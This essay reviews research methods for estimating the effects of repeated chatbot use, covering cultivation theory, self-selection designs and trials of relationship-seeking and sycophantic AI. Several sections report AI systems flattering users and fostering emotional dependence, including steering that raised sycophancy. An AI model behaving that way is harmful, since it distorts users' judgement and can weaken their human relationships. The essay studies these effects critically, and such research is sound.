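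The batting comparison assumes that, apart from skill, only luck separates the batters. People, however, differ for many lasting reasons in how readily they apologise, and these differences don't cancel out over time. Averaging over 12 quarrels would raise a $d$ of 0.26 to 0.90 if all the variation in willingness to apologise were luck, but only to 0.35 if half of it came from lasting differences between people. In both cases, averaging leaves the gap in rating points unchanged.

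Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, object to how researchers use the argument that small effects accumulate. Of 48 articles they examined that cited a later defence of small effects, 31 did so to justify the importance of some effect, and none considered arguments against. They ask anyone who claims that an effect will grow to name the mechanism and explain why opposing mechanisms won't cancel it. For example, people may habituate to an influence, or resist it once they notice it. Some outcomes, such as well-being, also tend to return to a personal set point after a disturbance.

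Context can also reverse an effect. Anvari and colleagues mention a programme that brought evidence-based marriage support to eight places in the United States. It helped couples in one place, made no difference in six and did harm in the eighth, perhaps because the programme served poorer couples than the middle-class ones in the underlying research.

The two sides agree more than their dispute suggests. Abelson limited the claim to processes whose effects accumulate, and Funder and Ozer list habituation and the body's self-regulation among the reasons why some effects do not. *Boundary conditions for the practical importance of small effects in long runs*, a comment on their article, accepts the long-run argument but warns against extrapolating too far and against measures that don't capture what they are supposed to. Anvari and colleagues also say that people who dismiss an effect have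 the same burden and should explain why it would not accumulate.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about what to assume without data, and the sceptics have the better case. Abelson suggested that the persuasive effect of advertising might accumulate, but the effect of the Texas campaign ads was gone the week after they aired. Repeating such ads would therefore restore the effect without making it larger.

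### Television and the "mean world"

Unlike single-session experiments, studies of years of television viewing could compare people after long exposure but could not tell what any one evening had added. George Gerbner and colleagues developed cultivation analysis, which, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Audience Research* explains, examines how far heavy exposure to television's most stable and repetitive patterns shapes beliefs about the real world.

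Since television drama is full of crime, Gerbner expected heavy viewers to see the world as more dangerous. He measured the "cultivation differential", which is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the answer television suggests minus the percentage of comparable light viewers who do. In an example from A First Look at Communication Theory, heavy viewers estimated that 5% of people work in law enforcement, while light viewers estimated 1%. Heavy viewers were also more suspicious of other people's motives, which Gerbner called the mean world syndrome.

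The differential is small on average. Across about 400 samples collected since the 1970s, the correlation between viewing and such beliefs is about 0.11, equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.2 between two groups of equal size. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found a similar average of 0.123 for social media across 66 samples. Even if viewing caused the whole correlation, years of heavy viewing would have changed beliefs by fewer standard deviations than one chat changed willingness to repair in study 3. The outcomes are too different for a strict comparison, but the figures are a reason not to multiply a single-session effect by the number of sessions.

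The differential could also understate television's influence, because light viewers watch some television too and talk to people who watch more. It could overstate that influence if heavy viewers were more fearful to begin with. Exposure is itself measured by questionnaire answers, and *Cultivation Theory and Research* (Potter, 1994) states the theory's central proposition in terms of viewers who "say" they are exposed to more television.

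Even a perfect estimate of the total would not show how it built up. Without habituation, the total levels off at $e/(1-r)$. This is 0.2 whether each evening adds 0.002 and 99% survives to the next, or each evening adds 0.1 and half survives. The long-run correlation is the same in both cases, but a viewer who gave up television would lose half the effect after about ten weeks in the first and by the next evening in the second.

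Hermann and colleagues found larger correlations for exposure to specific kinds of content than for social media use in general, and smaller correlations in studies that measured active use. Hours spent with a chatbot may therefore be a poor measure of dose, since they count an hour of help with a spreadsheet the same as an hour of advice about a marriage.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

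In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour in measured steps and followed people through 20 conversations. A relationship-seeking model jokes, simulates emotion, claims lived experiences, confides in the user and shows interest in the bond between them.

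The team controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. As a language model works towards a reply, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector $v$ is a fixed list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer of the model:

$$h' = h + \lambda v,$$

where $h$ is the original list and $\lambda$ sets the dose. To find $v$, Kirk and colleagues assembled about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other more likely. They applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at five doses from −1, the coldest and most formal, to +1, the warmest. In a calibration study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of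 coherence.

Written instructions could also make a model warmer, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. Steering also raised sycophancy scores, from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so people who got a warmer model also got a more sycophantic one.

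In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a dose, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 91% of those who started remained at the end. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

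The table compares the two relationship-seeking doses with the two relationship-avoiding ones in the four-week trial. All figures except those for health are points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | None detected |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Gap narrowed |
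| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Gap widened |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared at the end, adjusted for the start |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Compared at the end, adjusted for the start |

The engagement ratings show something close to habituation. If the warm model's advantage over the cold one shrank by a constant proportion, about 95% of it remained from one session to the next, a much slower decline than in the earlier example, where 80% remained. Only about half of the change came from people growing bored with the warm model, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per session. The rest came from the cold model's ratings, which rose by 0.19 points per session. A single session would have exaggerated the lasting appeal of warmth partly because people had not yet got used to the cold model.

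Attachment grew while this appeal faded. Kirk and colleagues describe the pattern as a separation of "liking" from "wanting", terms from addiction research for the pleasure of an experience and the drive to seek it again. They measured wanting by separation distress, the weekly rating of sadness in the table. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all doses, including the coldest, and faster at higher doses. By a rough calculation, the gap in distress between warm and cold models widened by just under three points from the first week to the last, about half the overall rise. Most of the increase in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI, so some of it may reflect the end of a daily routine rather than attachment built up over repeated sessions.

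The researchers also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting went up or down. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency forming. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. The main classification used only the direction of each trend, counting a very slight drop in liking the same as a steep one, so the 23% is not a rate of addiction.

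#### The peak at a moderate dose

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship peaked at a dose of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that very effusive behaviour puts people off, as almost-human robots do. They also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 on the same behaviour and placed the median 2025 model at about +0.28, closer to the peak than to either extreme.

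Many single-session experiments compare two versions of a chatbot and make them as different as possible to get a clear result. If the effect of a behavior such as flattery rises and then falls as the behavior gets stronger, such a comparison can understate the effect of a milder product. The flattery in study 3 might have influenced people more if it had been less complete. Nobody has tested this for advice about quarrels, and a test would need more than one strength of flattery.

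#### Effects that appeared only after repetition

A month after a single session, the model's warmth had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship (a difference of 1.3 points), but after four weeks of conversations the difference was 5.8 points. Beliefs about whether AI systems are really conscious followed the same pattern, with differences of 0.9 and 4.9 points. Someone with only the single-session results would conclude that warmth affects neither.

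The timing of the questions and differences between the groups could also explain the result. People in the four-week trial answered immediately after their last conversation, while those in the single-session study had not talked to the AI for a month. A single session might have had an effect that faded during that month. Kirk and colleagues recruited both groups from the same pool but did not randomise people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

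Comparing the two studies on whether people said goodbye to the AI avoids the delay. At the end of their last session, people in both studies could leave at once or stay, for no extra pay, to say goodbye. In the four-week trial 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were twice as high as after a single session. The dose affected this decision only in the four-week trial, and the effect was not simple, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, and the warm and cold models did not differ significantly on average.

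A better design would randomly assign people to one, four or 12 sessions and schedule everyone's last session for the same day. The groups would then differ in how many times they had used the AI but not in how recently. A second measurement a month later would show whether repetition also makes an effect last longer.

#### No gain in health

Four weeks with a warmer model neither improved nor harmed psychosocial health. The 95% interval for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. For social health, which covers loneliness and social contact, it was −0.02 to 0.10. Both intervals rule out all but small average effects. People felt better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, but this difference shrank over the month.

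Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or politics, and those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. The comparison with the single-session group suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the emotional ones did nothing, so the researchers describe a missed opportunity rather than direct harm. That interpretation depends on the comparison with the single-session group, which they did not randomise.

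Over 20 short conversations, people could clearly tell whether the AI remembered them, but its memory didn't affect their health or how engaging they found the AI.

### Many rounds in one session

Some experiments repeat a task many times in one sitting, which is quicker and cheaper than bringing people back. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) did this with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about prediction. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first held $1. They were told that the second held $3 if an AI had predicted they would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both, though no AI was really making predictions. Because the contents were already fixed, taking both always paid $1 more. Even so, 41% to 45% of people in the single-round experiments with a supposed AI predictor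 took only the second box, as if the AI knew what they would do.

The 201 people in study 4 played five rounds in a row and saw the result after each. For one group, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only the second got nothing. The share who took only the second box fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the fifth, compared with 15.3% in an earlier study where a random device filled that box. Naito and Shirado conclude that the AI's influence persisted despite repeated failure, though the 15.3% comes from different people who played only once.

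Five rounds in one sitting are closer to one long session than to five sessions. Only moments pass between rounds, so almost nothing fades and $r$ is close to 1. Participants also have no chance to think about the result overnight or hear a friend's opinion of it. The decline over five rounds shows how people respond to immediate feedback, but not whether they would be just as credulous again a week later.

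Rounds in quick succession can also tire people in a way that weekly sessions would not, because people have time to recover between weekly sessions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made eight financial decisions with AI advice in about 15 minutes. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable became less willing to accept the advice as the session went on, although it was always sound. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's opinion against one's own, and the decline was smaller when the AI sometimes withheld advice. Part of the decline may come from the study's design, because in the last two rounds the AI always recommended switching, even when the person's first choice was already a good one.

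### Learning whether the advice was good

Over months of use, people can see how a chatbot's advice turns out. Someone who follows it and regrets it may trust it less next time, which would reduce its effect in later sessions. People can't learn this way in a single session that ends before they act on the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues deliberately gave no feedback, because doctors and financial advisers often learn only months later, or never, whether a decision was right.

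The outcome of a quarrel is hard to interpret as feedback on advice. If a sister stays angry, her brother can't know whether an apology would have helped. If 70% of quarrels end well with good advice and 50% with flattering advice, a user who knew both figures would still need about 26 quarrels to get ten-to-one evidence that their chatbot flatters them. At one quarrel a month, that takes more than two years. People learn faster from a recipe that fails or a program that crashes. They may therefore reasonably come to trust a chatbot because of its help with such tasks, and then extend that trust to its advice about quarrels.

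Feedback can even make bad advice look good. In study 4 of Naito and Shirado, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over the five rounds because people adapted to the supposed AI's predictions, which never changed. Similarly, a chatbot that describes someone's brother as hostile may persuade them to stop calling him. If he then stops calling too, the description seems accurate.

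The four-week trial weakly suggests that people reassess advice. Helpfulness ratings of emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those of political conversations, or about five points by the end. Participants may have found that the AI's suggestions about their health, work and relationships did not help much. They may also have run out of things to talk about, since they had to choose a topic from the same list of 25 every weekday.

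## Accounting for who chooses to use AI advice

In almost all of these experiments, researchers decided which chatbot each participant talked to. The average effect therefore includes people who would never have used the chatbot on their own, or who would have stopped as soon as it complimented them. But a claim about habitual use concerns only people who keep using it.

### Why experiments and surveys disagreed about persuasion

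By the 1950s, experiments and surveys on persuasion seemed to contradict each other. In experiments, a third to a half of the audience often changed their opinions after a single message. Surveys found far less change. In the best-known survey, on the 1940 US presidential election, the campaign seemed to have changed the positions of only about 5% of respondents.

Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, argued that the experimental and survey results could both be right. Experimenters give a message to a captive audience, which includes people who disagree with it. In ordinary life, people mostly encounter messages they already agree with, so their attitudes have little room to change. The experiments therefore measured the average effect across supporters and opponents, while the surveys mainly measured the effect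 on supporters.

Hovland gave other reasons. Experimenters measured opinions soon after the message, before people had talked it over with friends. They often worked with students and used speakers whom students respected. They picked topics on which opinions could shift, whereas survey researchers asked about voting, where people have strong loyalties. Study 3 of Cheng and colleagues also took its measurements within minutes, but it concerned people's own quarrels, on which opinions are probably harder to shift.

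A year later, Joseph Klapper argued in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) that the media usually reinforce people's existing opinions and seldom change them. People choose messages they find agreeable, interpret them to fit what they already think and remember the parts they like, and their families and friends tend to reinforce those opinions too. Klapper expected the media to change opinions mainly when these influences were absent or themselves favoured change.

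Reinforcement can still do harm by preventing a change that would otherwise have happened. Suppose a man is furious with his brother and would normally calm down within a week. If he consults a flattering chatbot every evening, he may be just as furious a week later. Surveying him at the start and end of that week would show no change, even though the chatbot has prevented an apology. A randomised experiment with a follow-up would detect this effect, because people without the chatbot would have calmed down by then.

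### How one average can hide opposite patterns

Let $p$ be the share of people who would choose a tool if they could. The average effect in an experiment that assigns everyone is then

$$\tau = p\,\tau_{\text{choosers}} + (1-p)\,\tau_{\text{others}}.$$

When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose an AI, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Suppose, then, that 55% of people would choose an affirming chatbot over a disapproving one. The effect on willingness to repair in study 3, a $d$ of 0.26, could be the average of 0.10 among these choosers and 0.45 among the rest. Flattery would then mostly affect people who would avoid it at home, and the experiment would greatly overstate the harm to actual users. If the effect were instead 0.40 among choosers and 0.09 among the rest, the experiment would understate that harm. The data would also fit an effect of zero among choosers and 0.58 among everyone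 else.

A forced-exposure study can't distinguish these cases, however many people take part, because it doesn't record who would have chosen what. It also isn't obvious which case is more likely. People who pick a flattering chatbot may already be so sure of themselves that flattery adds little to their confidence, as Hovland would have expected. But they may also pick it because they trust it, and so take its verdict more seriously. In study 3, flattery appeared to have more effect on people who liked AI, which fits the second explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

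### Letting some people choose

Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self-Selection*, proposed keeping random assignment but adding a group of people who choose for themselves. Applied to study 3, their design would have one group assigned to the affirming chatbot, one assigned to the disapproving chatbot, and one in which each person chooses between them.

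People in the third group who turn down the affirming chatbot get the disapproving one, just as they would have in the second group. So if the second and third groups differ on average, the difference must come from people who chose flattery. Dividing it by their share of the group gives the effect on them, and a similar subtraction gives the effect on everyone else:

$$\tau_{\text{choosers}} = \frac{\bar Y_{\text{free}} - \bar Y_{\text{disapproving}}}{p}, \qquad \tau_{\text{others}} = \frac{\bar Y_{\text{affirming}} - \bar Y_{\text{free}}}{1-p}.$$

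The table shows average willingness to repair, in standard deviations relative to the disapproving group, for the two cases that a forced-exposure study can't tell apart.

| Group | Choosers lose 0.10, others 0.45 | Choosers lose 0.40, others 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the disapproving chatbot | 0 | 0 |
| Assigned to the affirming chatbot | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Free to choose | −0.06 | −0.22 |

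The last row is also useful by itself because it estimates the effect on a whole population of letting people choose flattery instead of giving everyone the critical chatbot.

The drawback is that dividing by $p$ magnifies the random error. CRAN's *Gaines and Kuklinski (2011) Estimators for Hybrid Experiments*, the documentation of a software package for this method, includes an example that uses the original data on attack ads. The ads lowered Republicans' ratings of Barack Obama by an estimated 5.6 points on average, by 9.5 points among those who would choose to see them and by 3.4 among the others. But the standard error for the choosers was 13.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 35 points to a rise of about 16. None of the three estimates was statistically significant. In the AI example, the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of its three groups to have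 an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.35 between choosers and others.

The subtraction also assumes that someone who chose the flattering chatbot responds to it as they would have if a researcher had assigned it. If AI emotional support is better only when people choose it, as the title of one 2026 article states, this assumption fails for at least some outcomes.

Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson used a similar design to study partisan television in *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* (2013). They assigned half their participants to a liberal, a conservative or an entertainment programme and let the other half choose among the three. They concluded that partisan shows have less influence when the audience has other options, partly because many viewers choose to watch something else.

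With three programmes, however, the subtraction no longer works. Someone who turns down the conservative show may watch either of the other two, so the free-choice group's average mixes three kinds of people, and there are too few averages to separate them. Arceneaux and Johnson could compare an audience that had a choice with one that did not, but they could not isolate the effect of a particular programme on the people who chose it.

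### Asking for preferences before assigning

De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019), in *Persuading the Enemy*, dealt with this by first asking 7,298 Americans which source they would pick for a news article: Fox News (right-leaning), MSNBC (left-leaning) or the Food Network. Participants then answered unrelated questions, so that their first answer would be less likely to influence what they did next. The researchers let a random half choose an article and assigned the other half one at random. The Fox and MSNBC articles were nearly identical, except that one opposed legalising marijuana and the other supported it. The Food Network articles were about grocery shopping.

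Among people who chose their own article, Fox readers were 16 points (0.72 standard deviations) more conservative on marijuana than MSNBC readers, on a scale of 0 to 100. The half who were assigned an article showed how much of such a gap a single article can produce.

| Source the person said they would choose | Effect of reading Fox instead of MSNBC |
|---|---|
| Food Network | 4 points more conservative |
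| Fox News | 3.5 points more conservative |
| MSNBC | Smaller, not statistically significant |

Attributing the whole gap between the two readerships to the articles would overstate their effect at least fourfold. But selection does not account for all of the other 12 points. Many of these people had watched or read partisan news for years, which may have shaped both their opinions and their choice of source. The experiment estimates how one more article affects people with a given preference, but not how years of partisan news affected them.

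De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues conclude that partisan media are most likely to persuade people who would prefer entertainment. The figures barely support this ranking, because the effects on the first two groups differ by half a point and, by a rough calculation, the standard error of that difference is about two points. Still, the experiment shows that an article can persuade people who would have chosen it, which is evidence against the strictest reading of Klapper.

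People don't always choose what they say they would. If the mismatches are random, they make the groups look more alike than they are. In the AI example, if one in five people in each group would actually pick the other chatbot, true effects of 0.10 and 0.45 would appear as 0.17 and 0.38.

Because half of the participants made a real choice, the researchers could count how many contradicted their earlier answer and work out how much these mismatches might matter. They first calculated the highest and lowest possible effects if these people could hold any opinion. They then limited how far these people's opinions could differ from everyone else's, and asked how large the difference would have to be before even the direction of the effect became uncertain.

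Asking first also requires fewer participants. If stated preferences were accurate, about 520 people in each of two groups would be enough to detect the difference of 0.35 between choosers and others. The design by Gaines and Kuklinski would need 1,600 in each of three groups.

#### Asking for a price

A single choice doesn't show how strongly people prefer the option they picked, and it also depends on the alternative. More people would pick a flattering chatbot over a blank screen than over a phone call with a good friend, so the group of "choosers" changes with what else the researchers offer. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, warns that changing the alternative can even reverse a study's conclusion about which group is more affected.

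Srinivasan's solution is to ask people for the lowest payment they would accept for watching a one-minute ad. A random draw then sets the wage. People who asked for that wage or less take part and receive the full wage, and the others do not. Asking for more than one's real minimum can't raise the wage, but it can make someone miss a deal they wanted, so people do best by answering honestly.

In September 2025, 823 of 883 recruits agreed to take part, nearly all for $1, and watched an ad for gun control, an ad against it or a public service film about texting while driving. The ad for gun control moved gun laws up people's ranking of five issues by an average of 0.15 places, which was not statistically significant. The estimated shift was 0.33 places (95% interval 0.01 to 0.66) among the third of people with the lowest prices and zero among the third with the highest. Chance could easily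 account for this difference, which has a standard error of about a quarter of a place, although Srinivasan presents it as an effect that the average had hidden. The experiment is more useful as an example of how to look for such a pattern.

Prices in a survey may also be weak evidence of people's habits. They were only modestly related to how often people said they skipped ads, and Srinivasan acknowledges that researchers have little direct evidence that laboratory choices predict choices elsewhere. The method also can't estimate effects on the most reluctant people, because it leaves them out of the experiment.

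### Paying habitual users to change or stop

Each of these participants saw one programme, article or ad. Researchers can study a habit by recruiting people who already have it and paying a random selection of them to change it.

In *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes* (2025), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla report paying some regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week in September 2020. Afterwards, they were about five percentage points more likely than the other regular viewers to believe that people can suffer from long Covid, and about seven points more likely to support voting by mail. Once the payments stopped, most went back to their old viewing and the differences largely faded.

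The experiment estimates the effect of switching channels on regular Fox viewers who are willing to watch CNN for money. This effect is much more relevant to public concern about partisan news than the effect of one clip on a student who never watches partisan news. But the experiment doesn't show what those viewers would believe if they had never started watching Fox.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users in autumn 2018 and asked how much each would want to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. The 61% who would do it for less than $102 entered the experiment. A random selection of them received $102 and deactivated, while the rest carried on as before.

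Those who stopped using Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. They knew less about the news, held less polarised views on political issues and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. After the four weeks, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group. Allcott and colleagues also estimated the effect on well-being by comparing heavier and lighter users, as in a survey, and got a considerably larger figure because selection exaggerated a real but small harm.

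The 0.09 applies only to people who would stop for $102. If stopping helped the other 39% twice as much, the average for all recruits would be about 0.12, and if it did nothing for them, about 0.05. The experiment also measured only the effect of stopping for a month while one's friends stay on Facebook. Some benefits of leaving may take longer to appear, and the relief of a break may wear off. Participants also knew whether they had given up Facebook and could guess what the researchers expected, so demand effects are harder to rule out than when people don't know which version of a chatbot they have.

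A similar trial could recruit people who ask a chatbot about their relationships every week and pay some of them to stop for a month. A second group could switch to a more critical version of the chatbot, and a third could continue as usual. The trial would then compare current use with both no use and use of a less flattering chatbot.

The results would depend on what people did instead. Some would call a friend, and others would quietly use another company's chatbot. Researchers should still compare the groups as assigned, because people who keep to the agreement probably differ from those who don't. Dropping those who don't would bring back the selection that random assignment removed. Researchers could ask to see usage records to find out how much the groups' chatbot use differed.

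### Heavy users in a four-week trial of ChatGPT

A trial can randomly assign people to chatbots but still let them choose how much to use the chatbots. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of interacting (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time spent socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

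The assigned conditions had no statistically significant effect on these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Although both results come from the same randomised trial, only the first is an estimate of a causal effect, because it compares randomly assigned groups. The second compares people who chose to use the chatbot by different amounts.

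The null result rules out large differences between the ways of interacting, but not small ones. Each way had about 327 people, so without further adjustment, a 95% interval for the difference between two of them would extend about 0.15 standard deviations either way. Since everyone used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

People may have used the chatbot heavily because they were having a bad month. Heavy users could then be lonelier than other participants even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 participants go through a break-up or lose a job during the trial. They average 3.0 on a four-point loneliness scale at the end, and 30% of them become heavy users. The other 800 average 2.0, and 5% of them become heavy users. The heavy users are then 60 people who had a bad month and 40 who did not, and their average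 loneliness is 2.6, compared with about 2.2 for everyone else.

Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove this gap, because the break-ups came later. The mechanism is plausible for chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a 12-month panel study, found that feeling less socially connected predicted later increases in people's use of social chatbots. Selection could also hide a benefit, if lonely people used ChatGPT heavily and would have been even lonelier without it. Or heavy use may have made people lonelier. The comparison between heavy and light users would look much the same in all three cases.

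To find out how the amount of use affects people, researchers would have to randomise it. For example, they could ask some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for 30, then compare the two groups by the time they were assigned, regardless of how long each person actually chatted.

#### Adjusting for time spent

Controlling for amount of use can also distort the comparison between randomly assigned groups. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, describe the same trial and report that voice models were associated with better emotional well-being "when controlling for usage duration". But participants chose how long to use the chatbot after being assigned a version, so the version may have influenced their choice.

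Suppose voice makes everyone chat longer and has no other effect. Among people who chat for 20 minutes a day, those with text will mostly be people who badly wanted company, while those with voice will include many who just found it pleasant to talk. The voice users will then seem better off than text users with the same usage, even though voice has done nothing for their well-being. Adjusting for something that happens after assignment can create a difference where none exists, unlike adjusting for a rating taken beforehand. A causal claim about voice should therefore rest on the unadjusted comparison of the assigned groups, in which Fang and colleagues found no significant effect.

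#### Assigned conversations compared with ordinary life

Fortune (2026) reports on a larger experiment in which researchers asked half of 12,365 people to hold personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days, while a control group had no assigned conversations and went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations. But compared with the control group, they became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life, ate more meals alone, and spent less time with friends and family.

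This is much better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation with heavy use, but it is an effect of forced exposure. The chatbot group included people who would never have confided in a chatbot by choice. Others might have done so only when nobody else was available, such as at two in the morning, whereas a daily assignment may take the place of dinner with a friend. On the other hand, people who choose to confide in chatbots may do so for years and for much longer each day, so the trial could also understate the harm to them.

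#### What ChatGPT's own records show

Phang and colleagues also studied people who had chosen to use ChatGPT in ordinary life. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users speak with the model. Starting in late 2024, anyone who ranked in the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on any day joined a group of "power users" and stayed in it. The researchers compared this group with a random sample of other voice users.

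To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. The team used a language model to check each one against set questions, such as whether the user seemed lonely or whether the chatbot had used a pet name. They ran about 36 million of these checks on more than three million conversations. Signs of emotional involvement were generally more common among power users, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs.

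These signs don't show how the chatbot affected people. The check records a lonely conversation when someone tells ChatGPT that they are lonely, so the result may only mean that lonely people talk to it more. How people joined the group also complicates following them over time. Many will have joined on a day when they used the chatbot unusually heavily, and their use will tend to fall afterwards even if their attachment to the chatbot doesn't change.

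In a survey with 4,076 responses, power users and other users gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority in either group saw it as a friend. Phang and colleagues point out that people chose whether to answer. The survey also appeared only on the website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so people who used only the phone app never saw the survey.

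The records reveal a group of users whom ordinary trials would miss. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy voice users, at a time when ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users. A random sample of 981 users would almost certainly include none of them, so even a perfectly run trial of that size could find no harm on average while a few thousand people were becoming dependent. OpenAI could use its records to invite such people to a withdrawal experiment. But they would probably want more money to stop than anyone else, so a trial that offered everyone the same payment would lose many of the dependent users it was meant to study.

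## What trials lasting weeks found

By late 2026, several teams had studied people who used a chatbot repeatedly over days or weeks, which makes it possible to check some predictions based on single-session experiments. For a fair check, both studies must measure the same outcome and use the same comparison condition. Few pairs of studies do both, so some apparent contradictions only reflect differences in what researchers asked or when they asked it.

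### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

Ibrahim and colleagues ran both kinds of study between January and April 2026, using one version of GPT-4o throughout. They first asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem, either with someone close to them or with an AI. People wanted much more emotional support ($d$ = 0.77) and esteem support, meaning recognition of their strengths ($d$ = 0.64), from a person than from an AI, but about the same amount of information from each. In a single conversation, however, the sycophantic AI beat the neutral one most clearly on emotional and esteem support, and the two did not differ significantly on information ($d$ = 0.07).

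The predictions about relationships come from study 3 in the article, a single-conversation experiment with 592 people. Talking to the sycophantic AI made people expect a talk with a confidant to take more effort, and it made them feel less need for such a talk. Both effects were slightly larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. If these effects carried over into ordinary life, a few weeks of conversations with the AI should leave people feeling less understood by others, and perhaps seeing less of them.

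Study 4 tested this in a sample of 1,364 US adults that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They picked from 16 topics involving possibly unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers used these topics because uncritical approval could do real damage. The AI remembered nothing between conversations.

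| Outcome in study 4 | Sycophantic compared with neutral AI | Status in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close people over AI as advisers | Smaller ($d$ = 0.19) | Primary |
| Feeling understood by other people | Not significant ($d$ = −0.08) | Primary |
| Intellectual humility | Not significant ($d$ = 0.01) | Primary |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Not significant ($d$ = 0.06) | Primary |
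| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | Lower ($d$ = 0.20) | Exploratory |
| Time spent with other people | Not significant ($d$ = −0.03) | Additional |

Average satisfaction with social contact was 5.51 on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference equivalent to one person in five answering one point lower. Each group had about 340 people, and the 95% interval around each estimate is roughly ±0.15. But people who used the sycophantic AI did not feel significantly less understood by others or spend significantly less time with them. Participants in study 3 were predicting a conversation, whereas over the three weeks people talked to their friends and relatives, who may have been easier to talk to than expected.

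The article's full title claims that sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying "over time", but the evidence on effort comes from single conversations and the evidence on satisfaction from one exploratory measure. The effects also did not clearly build up. The shift towards AI advice, 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, appeared early and persisted for all three weeks, which is consistent with each conversation renewing the effect. Of the ratings people gave after every session, only feeling understood by the AI rose, and it rose faster with the sycophantic AI.

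The effect on certainty is the clearest example of a single-session result that did not reappear in a longer trial. After one conversation, people rated the sycophantic AI higher than the neutral AI for giving them confidence and clarity ($d$ = 0.39). In the three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but no more certain than people who used the neutral one. The two questions differed somewhat, but the result supports the suspicion that a good part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found between affirmed and criticised participants came from the criticism.

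#### What the neutral comparison leaves out

People who used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral AI, but they were not necessarily less satisfied than people who used no AI. The neutral AI may have improved people's social lives slightly while the sycophantic one had no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about satisfaction every week, but the no-AI group completed only the first and last surveys.

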